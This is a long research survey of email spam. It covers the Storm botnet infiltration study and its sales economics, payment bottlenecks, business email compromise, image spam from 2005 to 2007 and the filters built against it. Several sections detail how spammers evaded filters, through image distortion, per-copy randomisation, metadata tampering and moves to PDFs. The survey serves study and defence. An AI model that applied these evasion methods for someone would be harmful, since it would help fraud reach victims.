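A spammer can fix a badly forged message number or a subject in capitals with one edit to the mailing software. It is harder to hide that the spam comes from a home connection, because it is sent from hijacked home computers. The computer can give a false name, but the receiving server can compare that name with the network address. Five of the ten surviving techniques that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer introduces itself. A technique may therefore persist even if it no longer fools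 anyone, because it is hard to abandon.

Some of spammers' simple mistakes also go uncorrected for a long time. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (Mason, 2005, jmason.ie) follows a public rule that matched one format of MIME boundary, the string that separates the parts of a message and that readers never see. The rule matched 17.5% of the spam in a collection from January 2004 to May 2005 and no legitimate mail. Mason chose it to show that a successful rule can stay effective long after publication, so it is not typical. Spammers who use somebody else's mailing program probably don't know what traces it leaves.

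It is hard to tell how often filters caused the extinctions. Developers write rules against tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak will usually decline even if no one filters it. Guerra and colleagues found that nearly every filter release worked best on spam from the year before it came out. This would happen if spammers were reacting to the rules, but also if the tricks were simply going out of fashion. Separating the two explanations would require comparing tricks that rules targeted with equally common ones that no rule covered.

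The proportions also depend on how the categories are defined. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 messages sent to South African servers between 2003 and 2007. They classed 51% of the tests as extinct, close to the original figure, but 31% as co-existent, more than twice the original figure. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, and their extinct group included tests that had hardly ever matched anything.

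The share of spam messages containing a link barely changed. *Introducing the Webb Spam Corpus* (Webb, Caverlee and Pu, 2006) found that it stayed between 85% and 95% in every month but one. Spammers could not drop the link because, for most of this spam, it was the payload.

The models' assumption of a single spammer who always finds the best reply fits these archives badly. Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages by which releases of the filter caught them. Even old releases mostly recognised the "classical" spam, which made up about a fifth of the total in 2010. Almost half was of a newer kind, and the 2007 and 2009 releases caught about 99% of it. A free, up-to-date filter could therefore easily catch well over half of all spam. The researchers concluded that a filter faces many opponents at once, some of them still using old bulk-mail software.

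Both archives contain mail that somebody recognised as spam or that arrived at a trap, an address set up only to attract spam. A fraudulent message that convinced its reader, or that went to a few chosen people, is unlikely to be in either, so the best disguises are the most likely to be missing. Neither archive records whether a message reached an inbox or earned any money.

### Inside the Storm botnet

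In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured those missing steps on Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers under common control. The group had been visiting sites advertised in spam, and Storm's operators had begun to profile such visitors. Storm then flooded the group's machine with traffic, as one of the researchers recalls in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011).

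Storm's master servers sent each worker computer a message template, lists of words to vary it with, and a list of addresses. The worker generated a different message for every address and reported which messages mail servers had accepted. These instructions and reports passed through other hijacked computers, called proxies. Kanich and colleagues infected eight machines of their own, let Storm use them as proxies, and replaced the links in the instructions with links to harmless copies of the spammers' websites.

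One copy imitated an online pharmacy. It let visitors fill a shopping cart but returned an error when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale. The other imitated a site for electronic postcards, where the real spammers offered malware as "postcard software". The researchers replaced the malware with a program that only reported that someone had run it. Recipients got the same spam they would have received anyway, except that the link was safer.

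Over about six weeks in the spring of 2008, the researchers followed some 470 million messages in three campaigns.

| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits by people | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

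Three quarters of the messages never reached a content filter, because the address did not exist or the server refused the connection. Kanich and colleagues added their own accounts to the address lists to see what happened to the rest. Gmail put 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages in the inbox, about one in 15,000. Yahoo let through 0.00173% and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' university, on a slightly lenient setting, let through 0.131%. In the first postcard campaign, Gmail let through 0.00176%, Yahoo 0.000542% and Hotmail none. The researchers warn against ranking the services by one botnet's spam over a few weeks.

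These rates are too low to account for most of the visits. If every mailbox had been as well protected as Gmail's, about 24,000 of the pharmacy messages would have reached an inbox, and 44% of them would have had to produce a visit. At Yahoo's rate, only 6,000 would have reached an inbox, fewer than the number of visits. Some people may have clicked on links in their spam folders, but a better explanation is that many mailboxes had hardly any protection. The delivery reports support this, since many small domains accepted the spam even from computers on a widely used blocklist. People in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria responded most often and people in the United States least. The researchers attributed most of the national differences to filters and user education, because the countries with the highest response rates to the pharmacy messages also had the highest rates for the postcards.

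Much of the archived spam was easy to detect partly because spammers who earn money from unfiltered mailboxes don't need to get past Gmail's filter.

The study counted messages as they were sent, so unlike an archive, it includes those that nobody reported. Outside the test accounts, the researchers could count how many messages a server accepted and how many led to a visit, but not how many passed a filter. They also couldn't confirm that the 28 customers would have completed their purchases. With so few customers, the true average for a campaign of this size could be anywhere from about 19 to 40 sales. The researchers caution strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns, and reported rates do vary widely. The best-known earlier figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported in 2003 that a spammer selling a herbal stimulant had made 3,600 sales from ten million messages,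 a rate about 4,500 times as high as Storm's.

### What a better filter takes from the spammer

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or just under $100 each. The income from a campaign is a product:

income = messages sent × share delivered × share of delivered messages that lead to a sale × price

The pharmacy campaign's income was 347.6 million messages × 23.8% delivered × one sale per 2.95 million delivered messages × $97.57 per sale. If a new filter halves delivery and affects all recipients equally, income halves too, and doubling the number of messages restores it. The table applies this to the measured campaign, assuming the spammer paid just under $80 per million messages, as commercial spam senders reportedly charged.

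| Cut in delivery | Expected sales | Income | Extra messages needed to restore it | Price of sending them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | $2,732 | – | – |
| 50% | 14 | $1,366 | 348 million | $28,000 |
| 90% | 2.8 | $273 | 3.1 billion | $250,000 |
| 99% | 0.28 | $27 | 34 billion | $2.8 million |

At that price, the campaign would have lost money even without a better filter. It earned $7.86 per million messages, and the pharmacy's operators probably kept about half, leaving the spammer around $3.90. Sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be profitable. Virus Bulletin's *Riders on a Storm* (2008) notes that the measured response was well below what the anti-spam industry had assumed.

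Storm kept advertising the pharmacy anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the botnet's owners were promoting it for themselves, without paying anyone to send the mail. The pharmacy spam went to nearly the same mix of domains as the postcard spam, which only the owners had any reason to send, and both campaigns used addresses taken from the hard drives of infected computers. The researchers had seen about 1.5% of the network. Scaling up from that, they estimated that the pharmacy took in around $9,500 on each active day, or $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending. That is far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM researcher had spoken of.

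For an owner with low costs, a filter cuts profit by a larger percentage than income. Suppose sending costs the owner $1 per million messages, an invented figure, leaving a profit of $2.90 per million. If a filter halves delivery, the spammer's share falls to $1.95 per million and profit to $0.95, so the owner has to send about three times as many messages, an extra 700 million or so, to earn the same total profit. If sending costs more than $1.95 per million, sending more messages increases the loss.

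The botnet's owner also needs computers to send the spam from. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the postcard campaigns could recruit between 3,500 and 8,500 new bots a day, but a filter that stops pharmacy spam may also stop the postcards. Sending more spam gets a computer onto blocklists, and most domains accepted less of a bot's mail after it was listed.

The calculation assumes the filter improves everywhere. If only Gmail had halved the share it let through, Storm's earnings would hardly have changed. Halving delivery to the unprotected domains, even with a crude filter, would have reduced them far more.

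The spammer earned about three thousandths of a cent per message that a server accepted, and so could not afford to have anyone work on individual messages. Storm's templates let one person's work cover hundreds of millions of copies. The 2004 model assigns a cost to every change to every message, but Storm could vary the text for almost nothing per copy. The remaining drawback was that a disguise could lose readers by making the offer less appealing.

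### Banks as a bottleneck

A sale requires a working website, a supplier and someone to process the customer's card. Storm's sites had to stay up well after each message went out, since a tenth of the pharmacy visits came between a week and a month later. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of this chain that would be hardest to replace. They collected three months of spam from various sources, followed the links to identify the domains and servers behind them, and placed more than 100 orders. They then used the card transactions to identify the bank that had accepted each payment for the seller.

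Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and software in the study. Spammers used far more domains than banks, and could replace a blocked domain within minutes for a few dollars. Few banks would accept such a high-risk business, so a seller who lost one had to find another that would, pass its checks, and often leave part of the takings with it as security.

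The income formula multiplies by the share of payments that succeed, just as it does by the share of messages that arrive. Losing half of either has the same effect, and a spammer can make up for it by sending more. But payment can fall further and more suddenly than delivery. Thousands of organisations run their own filters and some run none, so delivery across the whole Internet never drops to zero. One bank's decision can stop every sale that depends on that bank, including sales to people whose mail is unfiltered, and sending more messages doesn't help a seller who cannot take money. Banks and card companies can cut off payment in this way, which the owner of a filter cannot do.

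The 95% figure covers only spam that reached the researchers' collections, so it leaves out any campaign that avoided them, however much it sold. The method also works only on spam that links to something that can be bought with a card, which excludes share tips and most fraud.

### From selling pills to redirecting payments

Spam is a smaller share of email than it was when these studies began. Kaspersky, a security company, reported that spam made up 70% to 80% of mail on the Russian Internet in 2006, with a peak of 91% on one day in November. For 2024, it reported just under 49% there and about 47% worldwide. Kaspersky relies on its own software to detect spam, so it counts any spam the software misses as legitimate mail.

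The decline led some observers to predict the end of the business. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu examined 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 and concluded that the business was instead becoming "more capricious". Volume is a poor guide to harm, because the most expensive email fraud now involves very few messages.

In *business email compromise*, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier, sometimes from that person's real account, and asks an employee to make a payment or change the bank details on an invoice. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints about it in 2024, with reported losses of $2.77 billion, an average of about $129,000 per complaint. To take in that much, Storm's pharmacy campaign would have needed about 1,300 orders, which at its rate of sales meant sending more than 16 billion messages. Phishing and related impersonation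 led to far more complaints, about 193,000, but only $70 million in reported losses. The gap in losses is probably smaller than it looks, since a stolen password often leads to a loss that the victim reports as something else.

With $129,000 at stake, a criminal can spend days on one message, studying the company and copying how its staff write, and language models now make that work cheaper. The payload is a plausible request with an account number. It needs no link, product name or website that has to stay up for a month, and its ordinary business vocabulary consists largely of good words. Storm's owners earned three thousandths of a cent per message, which was far too little to pay for this kind of work.

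The FBI's total covers only victims who noticed the fraud and reported it, most of them in the United States. It leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate comparable to the one based on Storm's 28 sales. The criminals still need a bank account to receive the transfer, and if the victim raises the alarm quickly enough, the bank may be able to freeze the money before they move it.

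## The image spam of 2005 to 2007: how the pictures were made

In the mid-2000s, many spammers advertising pills or shares to millions of strangers stopped disguising their words and put them in a picture attached to the message. They could not get past a text filter by using ordinary business language, as a fraudulent payment request can. Most mail programs displayed attached pictures automatically, so the reader saw the offer on opening the message, while a text filter could analyze only the words around the picture.

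In the invented filter from the first section, the words "Cheap watches, order today" add 5.1 points to the prior of 0.4. If the spammer moves all four words into a picture, the score drops from 5.5 to 0.4, far below the threshold of 4.6. Typing "meeting" and "Thursday" in the body lowers it further to −1.0, which corresponds to a 27% probability of spam.

Fumera and colleagues give examples of messages whose subject and body contain only bogus text, including a phishing message with all its real wording in the picture. Some spammers were less careful, and in another example the body text is easier to recognize as spam than the text in the pictures.

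### From a rarity to half of all spam

Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls in *The rise and rise of image-based spam* that a message consisting of a single picture was the first entry in the compendium of spammers' tricks, in January 2003. At that time spammers usually kept the picture on a website, and the mail program loaded it from there. When mail programs began to block remote pictures by default, spammers attached the pictures instead. The technique developed little until 2006.

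The table shows how quickly image spam spread. The figures for 2006 as a whole come from *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, a 2007 Princeton study by Wang, Josephson and colleagues that relied on reports by security companies. Graham-Cumming quotes figures from IronPort, another security company.

| Mail counted | Earlier share of spam with images | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Fumera and colleagues' own mailboxes | 4% (October 2004 to August 2005) | 25% (April to August 2006) |
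| SpamArchive, a public collection | 9% (2005) | 17% (January to June 2006) |
| IronPort's statistics | 1% (June 2005) | 16% (June 2006) |
| All spam, according to Wang and colleagues | 10% (start of 2006) | 35% (end of 2006) |

These numbers show the same trend but different levels, since each source received different mail. Daily figures also varied widely because image spam came in large campaigns. At a conference in October 2006, one filtering provider reported days on which image spam made up 95% of all spam, though 20% to 40% was typical. The security company Symantec put the peak at almost 52% in January 2007.

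### Who moved first

The early pictures contained clean, ordinary type, and filters had two ways to deal with them. One was to compute a signature, or hash, which is a short code derived from the contents of the image file. Once somebody had reported a picture as spam, the filter could recognize every exact copy by its code with very little computation. The other was to read the text with OCR and look for suspicious words. Spammers then began to distort their pictures.

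Fumera and colleagues wrote in 2006 that spammers were not yet obscuring the text in their images, and cited a 2005 study that had found the same. They expected spammers to start doing so later, perhaps with uneven backgrounds or the techniques used in CAPTCHAs, the twisted-letter puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. But Graham-Cumming describes spam from around January 2006 that had random lines drawn over the text and speckles scattered randomly in the background. Fumera and colleagues submitted their article in March 2006 and it appeared in December, so their statement fits the images of 2005 better than those of 2006. The images that Wang and colleagues collected between December 2006 and February 2007 included wavy, tilted and irregular lettering.

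Some of the distortion also slightly predates the OCR tools it was supposed to defeat. Graham-Cumming dates the announcement of OCR add-ons for SpamAssassin to the months after January 2006. Spammers could have anticipated OCR, because SpamAssassin's users had been discussing it since 2002. They also had a reason to add speckles even if nobody used OCR, since speckles change the file's signature.

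Other tricks from early 2006 split the message up. In one, the spammer typed drug names as text but replaced a letter in each with a tiny picture of that letter, so the filter found "Vi gra" where the reader saw the whole word. In another, the spammer cut a picture into rectangles at random places and used HTML to reassemble them on the screen. No single file contained the whole advertisement, and the random cuts gave each message different files.

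From August 2006 spammers used animated GIFs, image files that hold several frames and display them in turn. At first they surrounded the advertisement with frames of random noise that lasted a fraction of a second, hoping the filter would examine the wrong frame. A filter could easily counter this by picking the frame with the longest display time, because the advertisement had to stay on screen long enough to be read. In one example, the advertisement stayed for 17 seconds, while a decoy with the word "BUY" appeared for a hundredth of a second.

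Spammers next split the picture across several transparent frames, so that no frame contained the whole message but together they formed a readable image. They first divided the picture into strips and later into individual pixels. The developers of SpamAssassin's OCR add-on responded by merging the frames before reading them.

Spammers also tried typefaces that OCR could not read, but people could hardly read them either. The trick soon died out, and Graham-Cumming assumed that the spam had failed to get responses. Making the text illegible is the simplest defense against OCR, but spammers could not use it because recipients had to be able to read the message.

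### Templates and copies

Wang and colleagues describe two steps in making spam images. The spammer first makes a *template*, a master image that people can read but OCR cannot. They found four methods for this: wavy text, animation, deformed text with irregular handwriting or mixed colors, and rotated text. The second step is *randomisation*, in which a program varies the template so that no two recipients get the same file. They identified 17 methods of randomisation, which the table groups by what they change.

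| What changes | Methods |
|---|---|
| Layout | shifting the template on its canvas, cropping it, resizing it, rotating the text |
| Background and edges | dots, lines, lines in varying colors, shapes, a bar, a frame |
| Lettering | typeface, size, color, blur |
| Wording | different sentences on the same theme, different web addresses for the same product |
| File data | a few altered bits that make no noticeable difference to the picture |

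An invented share tip shows what each step achieves. A spammer holds shares in a small company called Harrow Tin (HRWT) and wants readers to buy the stock on Monday.

1. The spammer types "HRWT, now $0.40, buy Monday" in black on white and saves it as an image. The text filter finds none of these words in the message. OCR reads them easily, though, and after one report a signature catches every other copy.
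2. The spammer turns the image into a template by tilting the line and giving it a wave. OCR now produces fragments like "HFlVV7", which match no list of suspicious words. Every recipient would still get the same file, so the signature continues to work.
3. For each message, the program shifts the text by a few pixels, scatters some dots and makes the canvas slightly wider. Each copy now has its own signature, and reporting one no longer helps the filter recognize the rest.

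Spammers needed the template step to make the text unreadable to OCR and the randomisation step to prevent a single report from getting every copy blocked. Some methods serve both purposes. Rotation, for example, can make a template hard for OCR to read, and using a new angle for each copy can also defeat signatures.

Making a template takes human judgment, because somebody has to check that readers can still make out the tip. Readers must copy four letters exactly, so tilting the line is safer than deforming the letters. Randomisation, by contrast, needs no supervision as long as the changes stay small. Cosoi (2006), in *The medium or the message?*, drew on a few million spam images at the security company BitDefender and reported that a really new image appeared about once a day.

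Wang and colleagues inferred the two steps from the mail they received, while Stewart (2006), in *SpamThru Trojan Analysis*, observed them inside a botnet. Each hijacked computer downloaded an encrypted template containing the spam and its GIF, along with random phrases, sender names and several hundred addresses. For every message, the computer changed the width and height of the GIF and added a strip of random pixels at the bottom. In a second report, Stewart (2006) estimated that the botnet had 73,000 computers, enough in theory to send a billion messages a day.

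The changes were usually small. Wang and colleagues studied 1,071 pictures from seven email accounts, sorted into 178 batches that each came from one template. Spammers had shifted the template in 954 of the pictures, and in 276 that was the only change. The researchers thought spammers limited the changes to keep the pictures readable. Small changes were also enough to evade an exact signature, which fails if even one pixel is altered. The copies still looked alike to a person, and the researchers based their detector on that resemblance.

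This collection cannot show how many spammers skipped randomisation altogether. The researchers deleted identical files and then dropped any batch with only one picture left, so a campaign that sent everyone the same image would not appear in the data.

Cosoi found spammers inserting company logos into their pictures as noise. A filter trained on such a picture as spam might later block legitimate mail with the same logo, much as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes made the filter count ordinary words as evidence of spam.

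### Why share tips suited pictures

Web addresses work poorly in pictures. If the spammer makes the picture clickable, the address has to appear in the message's code, where a filter can look it up, but if the address appears only in the picture, the reader has to retype it. Some spammers still relied on retyping, and 38 of the pictures in the Princeton collection came from batches with varying web addresses. Share tips avoid this problem because they need no address. Frieder and Zittrain (2007) add in *Spam Works* that the spammer is also hard to trace, because the reader sends no money or reply. A spammer promoting shares also doesn't depend on the few banks that handled most card payments for spam-advertised goods.

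Alperovitch, Judge and colleagues estimated in *Pump-n-dump for fun & profit* that share tips, in text and images, made up as much as 30% to 40% of all spam on an average day at the time. Stewart concluded that sending them was a main purpose of the SpamThru botnet, whose operators had apparently broken into small investment news sites to steal readers' addresses.

Promoting a stock to sell it at a profit is known as "pump and dump", and is much older than email. Secureworks' *A Rustock-ing Stuffer* describes a stock priced at $0.0008 a share when about 11.5 million shares changed hands, shortly before a spam campaign recommended it. If the spammer bought them all, as the article assumes, they cost only about $9,200.

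Because share prices are public, researchers could measure whether stock spam worked without infiltrating a botnet. Frieder and Zittrain collected tips sent between January 2004 and July 2005 for more than 500 shares, nearly all quoted on Pink Sheets, a lightly regulated market for small companies. They compared these shares with randomly chosen ones from the same market. One of the recommended shares was the most heavily traded in the sample on 4% of days without tips and 70% of days with tips.

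Someone who bought on the day of the heaviest spam and sold two days after the campaign ended lost close to 5.5% on average, before brokerage fees. For the more heavily promoted shares, a spammer who bought the day before the campaign and sold on its busiest day gained 4.29% before costs. Frieder and Zittrain put the money involved in one cycle of spam at less than $100,000, so the gain would be under $4,300. That is not much more than the $2,732 in orders from Storm's pharmacy campaign, although the share spammer did not have to supply any goods.

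In *The Effect of Stock Spam on Financial Markets* (2006), Böhme and Holz measured the abnormal returns of 111 stocks, meaning the part of each price change that the stock's normal behavior does not explain. According to John Levine's post *Does pump and dump spam work?* (2006), on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, the average abnormal return was +1.7% on the day of the spam, followed by −0.9%, +0.9%, −1.1% and −0.9% on the next four days. Somebody who bought at the end of the first day had therefore lost about 2% four days later. Somebody who already owned the stock and sold on the first day made a small profit.

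These effects are small for such volatile shares, but other studies found the same pattern. Bouraoui (2015), in *Does 'Pump and Dump' Affect Stock Markets?*, examined 110 companies between February 2006 and October 2008 and also found that prices rose significantly on the first day and fell afterwards. None of the studies had data on the spammers' own trades, so the profit figures are estimates of what a spammer with good timing would have made.

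The studies also do not show that pictures worked better than text. Frieder and Zittrain used only plain-text messages. Böhme and Holz took their messages from Richardson's *Stock Spam Effectiveness Monitor* (2004), a website that collected share tips until August 2007. It recognized tips by their distinctive vocabulary, so it would tend to miss any that appeared only in a picture. The studies explain why spammers kept sending share tips, but the evidence that pictures helped them comes from the pictures' effect on filters.

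### The move to PDF files

Image spam declined almost as quickly as it had grown. The table gives Symantec's estimates for 2007, taken from *The State of Spam* (2007) and from two press reports, *Spam and the Housing Bust* in eWeek and *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down* in SC Magazine.

| 2007 | Image spam | PDF spam |
|---|---|---|
| January | 52% | – |
| March | 37% | – |
| April | 27% | – |
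| May | 16% | – |
| June | 14.5% | first campaigns |
| July | 8% | 2% to 8% |
| End of August | – | under 1% |

Other companies measured lower peaks but the same fall. Silicon Republic's *Spam hits all-time high during Q3 2007* reports that Commtouch's figure fell from 30% in the first quarter to under 5% in the third. An increase in other spam cannot account for this. Symantec found that spam remained at about 65% of all mail during these months, and even if total spam had doubled between January and July, the number of image messages would still have dropped by more than two thirds.

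Spammers first kept the pictures but changed how they delivered them. In May Symantec reported share-tip spam with images stored on legitimate picture-hosting sites, and in June it reported more messages with links to pictures. Spammers then began sending PDF files. One kind contained the same sort of share-tip picture as before, and spammers aimed it at more than 30 million people between June 17 and 27. Another looked like a professional investment newsletter and had no noise or distortion.

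Like the first image spam, the clean newsletter left its text undistorted, because many filters did not yet read text inside PDF files. A PDF is less convenient as an advertisement than an attached picture, however, because the recipient has to open it, while the picture appears by itself. In July, the security company BorderWare reported more than 30 image campaigns on any given day, over half of them using PDFs (Prince, 2007). Symantec estimated that PDF spam peaked at nearly 20%, then fell below 1% by the end of August. Spammers also tried Excel and zip files.

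### Why the pictures disappeared

Better filters are the most common explanation for the decline of image spam. When image spam reached a ten-month low in May 2007, Bradley Anstis of the security company Marshal said better filters were a possible reason, but he was unsure whether the decline would last (techpartner.news, 2007). In Microsoft's *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012), an analyst recalled the 2006 outbreak as the first major campaign that was good at evading filters, and wrote that most filters had since adapted.

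The timing does not fit perfectly, because Graham-Cumming reported in November 2006 that existing methods against image spam were already working, yet image spam's share kept rising until January 2007. The delay may only mean that many mail servers had not installed those methods. Better evidence is that spammers then moved the same stock tips from attached pictures to hosted pictures and PDFs, which made sense if the tips still earned money but the attached pictures no longer got through.

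Law enforcement may also help explain the decline. On March 8, 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended trading in 35 shares that spammers had promoted. Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009), in *The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails*, found that the average number of share tips in Richardson's collection fell from 51.1 a day before the suspensions to 7.6 afterwards. Before March, the recommended share gained 1.3% more than the market on the busiest day of a campaign. Afterwards it trailed the market by 1.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

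A suspension hurts the spammer directly, because nobody can sell the shares while trading is halted. But the fall in share tips in the collection may be partly due to the search method, since a search for words would miss tips that had moved into pictures and PDFs. Hu and colleagues say they cannot rule out changes in the data. Symantec's January peak also came before the suspensions, and the June PDF campaign promoted shares more than three months after them. Enforcement may well have made share tips less profitable, but it does not explain why other advertisers also gave up pictures.

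Pictures also took more bandwidth to send than text. Help Net Security's *Spam statistics* reports Symantec's finding that 84% of recent image spam averaged between 10 and 50 kilobytes, while most spam of all kinds was between 2 and 5. If a botnet's connections limit how much it can send, replacing a 30-kilobyte picture with 3 kilobytes of text lets it send ten times as many messages. But pictures had been just as large in 2006, when spammers were adopting them, so their size can explain why spammers dropped them once they lost their advantage over text, but not how they lost it.

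The explanations are compatible, and none of the published figures can be used to distinguish between them. Measuring the effect of filters would require the delivery rates of image and text spam from the same senders before and after a filter changed, but the companies mostly published counts of the messages they had received.

Most spammers went back to text. Virus Bulletin's *Average spam message size at record low* (2008) reports Marshal's finding that the average message had shrunk from almost 11 kilobytes in early 2007 to just over 2. Several major botnets were sending messages with a few lines and a link. Graham had expected filters to reduce spam to something close to this. IBM's researchers estimated that such messages made up about 90% of spam in the second quarter of 2008, according to ITBusiness.ca (2008). Image spam returned briefly, and IBM measured weekly shares of 13.5% in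 October 2008 and 13% in late April 2009.

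## Filters against image spam: reading text, image properties and near-duplicates

When image spam was at its height, researchers and filtering companies built detectors that examined the pictures themselves. Some read the words in a picture, some measured the file or its colors and textures, and others compared it with pictures already known to be spam. A spammer can defeat any of these detectors by changing what it measures, so a detector's usefulness depends on how much work that change takes and whether it makes the advertisement harder to read.

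### Reading the words in the picture

SpamAssassin's OCR add-on only checked whether the text extracted from an image contained words from a fixed list. Fumera and colleagues proposed running that text through the filter's ordinary text classifier, which gives every word a weight, because words in an image carry the same message as words typed in the body.

They tested this idea with an SVM, using spam from their own mailboxes and SpamArchive and legitimate mail from Enron. They trained the classifier only on typed text, to keep OCR errors out of its vocabulary, and always tested it on mail newer than its training mail. The table shows how much of the image spam it missed with a vocabulary of 20,000 terms when it was allowed to block at most 1% or 5% of legitimate mail.

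| Text given to the classifier | Own mailboxes, 1% limit | Own mailboxes, 5% limit | SpamArchive, 1% limit | SpamArchive, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and body | 36.9% | 7.7% | 30.0% | 4.7% |
| Subject, body and picture | 25.3% | 3.8% | 25.0% | 2.9% |
| Picture only | 19.0% | 4.8% | 22.9% | 5.7% |

At the stricter limit, the classifier did best when it ignored the body text of any message with a picture. That makes sense if the spammer had filled the body with innocent words, since the classifier then didn't count them. At the looser limit, it did better using both the body text and the text in the picture, because many of these spammers had also typed something that helped identify the message as spam. Even without reading the pictures, the classifier caught most of the image spam.

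Reading the text in images sometimes did harm. In the tests on the researchers' own mail at the 1% limit, averaged over several vocabulary sizes, adding this text let the classifier catch another 19.5% of the image spam but made it miss 3.9% that it had caught from the subject and body alone.

The classifier did about as well with the OCR output as with text that the researchers had typed out from the images by hand. It sometimes did slightly worse with the hand-typed text, because several of the words that the OCR software had missed were financial terms, which were common in Enron's legitimate mail and therefore counted as good words.

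The spammers in these collections had not yet distorted their text, so the experiment shows how well OCR works when spammers aren't trying to defeat it. None of the legitimate messages had pictures attached, so the test could not measure how often the filter would block legitimate images such as a scanned price list or an invitation. The samples were also small, and one of the three test sets from the researchers' mailboxes contained only 63 messages with pictures.

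OCR was also slow. Taylor and colleagues at Google gave converting pictures to text as an example of a useful feature that takes a lot of computation. Fumera and colleagues suggested leaving OCR to the last stage of the filter, and storing the extracted text with the picture's signature so that the server would not have to read identical copies again. Storing the text doesn't help when spammers randomise the pictures, because the copies are no longer identical. In SANS Internet Storm Center's *Dealing with images in your spam*, the operator of a lightly loaded server was happy with the add-on FuzzyOCR, but ran it only on mail that other checks had not already identified as spam. The operator thought that running it on all incoming mail would be too much for the servers of most large organizations.

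### How much distortion defeats OCR

Biggio and colleagues measured what happens once spammers fight back. No public collection contained enough pictures at different levels of distortion, so they wrote a program that imitated three methods they had seen in real spam:

- It gave every pixel of the letters a random color and filled the background with thin colored streaks.
- It moved letters up or down at random over a background of colored shapes.
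- It drew lines in the background color across clean text, which cut the letters into pieces.

They set the strength of each method by running two OCR programs on an 80-word text and counting the misread words. Full strength was the most distortion at which a person could still read the text. Text that people can barely read may sell badly, as spammers apparently found with the typefaces that defeated OCR.

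The researchers then took 1,779 spam messages with pictures, received between July 2006 and February 2007, and replaced every picture with the same clean advertisement, which contained words from the OCR module's list, such as "stock" and "company". They repeated the test with each of the three distortion methods at ten strengths, using a different random version of the distortion for each message.

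The OCR module recognized all the clean pictures. Random coloring quickly reduced its detection rate, even at low strengths. Cutting the letters had less effect until the strength passed 80%, and then detection fell sharply. At full strength, both methods reduced the detection rate to zero. Moving the letters was much less effective, and the module still recognized about 66% of the pictures at full strength.

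The complete filter held up far better. With its naive Bayes classifier and its network checks switched on, SpamAssassin still caught between 75% and 90% of the messages at full strength, depending on the method. (The network checks look up senders on blocklists and compare messages with shared reports of spam.)

The researchers also ran the filter on the messages with their original pictures, adding 253 messages that had more than one picture. The table shows the share of this real image spam that SpamAssassin caught.

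| Modules used besides the basic rules | With OCR | Without OCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Network checks | 51.4% | 46.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| Both | 86.8% | 80.8% |

The OCR module found listed words in about a quarter of this spam. But in the fullest configuration, the other modules had already caught most of those messages, so OCR added only six percentage points.

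The other modules kept working because distorting a picture changes nothing else in the message. The sending computer is still on a blocklist, the header still has its anomalies, and the typed text is the same. To get past all of these, a spammer also has to find an address that isn't blocklisted, fix the mailing software and write a convincing body. The OCR module's 3 points were not enough on their own to stop a message. More than 9% of the messages triggered the OCR module and still got through when the researchers switched off naive Bayes, but none did when it was on.

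Naive Bayes made the largest difference on the real pictures, but its success is partly due to the design of the experiment. The researchers trained it on spam from their own mailboxes and on legitimate mail from Enron that was several years older. The classifier could therefore have caught some spam by recognizing whose mailbox it came from. The tests included no legitimate mail, so they did not measure whether it would also have blocked the researchers' genuine messages. In the tests with artificial pictures, network checks alone did much better than naive Bayes alone, the reverse of the order in the table. The messages were nearly the same in both sets of tests, and it is unclear why the order changed.

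Biggio and colleagues concluded that OCR modules are useful mainly against senders who must keep their pictures undistorted, especially phishers. For the roughly 15% of image spam that got past the whole filter, they recommended methods that do not depend on reading the text.

### File properties

A filter can also classify an image by the properties of its file, without analyzing what the image shows. By late 2006, according to Graham-Cumming, filtering companies were checking the file's palette, whether it was animated and how strongly it was compressed.

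Dredze, Gevaryahu and Elias-Bachrach (2007), in *Learning Fast Classifiers for Image Spam*, trained classifiers on this kind of evidence. They wanted features that a program could extract quickly, so that a mail server could check every picture. Mehta, Nangia and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Image Spam using Visual Features and Near Duplicate Detection*, list the features by type. Of the 7,674 features, 7,195 came from the image's metadata, the technical information stored in the file, and 332 came from its format. The rest described the file's size and the picture's dimensions, colors, edges and noise. The metadata was the strongest evidence.

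Mehta and colleagues later tested their own method on the same spam, and their comparison implies that the earlier classifier was about 92% accurate on SpamArchive.

Results like this depend partly on how many duplicates a collection contains, because copies of the same picture can end up in both the training and the test data. The classifier then only has to recognize a picture it was trained on. A simple signature catches exact copies with very little computation, so a test without them better measures what the classifier adds.

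Spammers can easily change a file's metadata without affecting what the reader sees, so Mehta and colleagues expected classifiers based on such features to fail once spammers altered them. Graham-Cumming reported that some spammers had already begun to switch from GIF to PNG, label GIF files as JPEG, and deliberately damage files so that filters would have trouble decompressing them. Mehta and colleagues' software could not read almost 3,000 of the 13,621 files in their copy of SpamArchive's image spam, which they attributed to deliberate manipulation.

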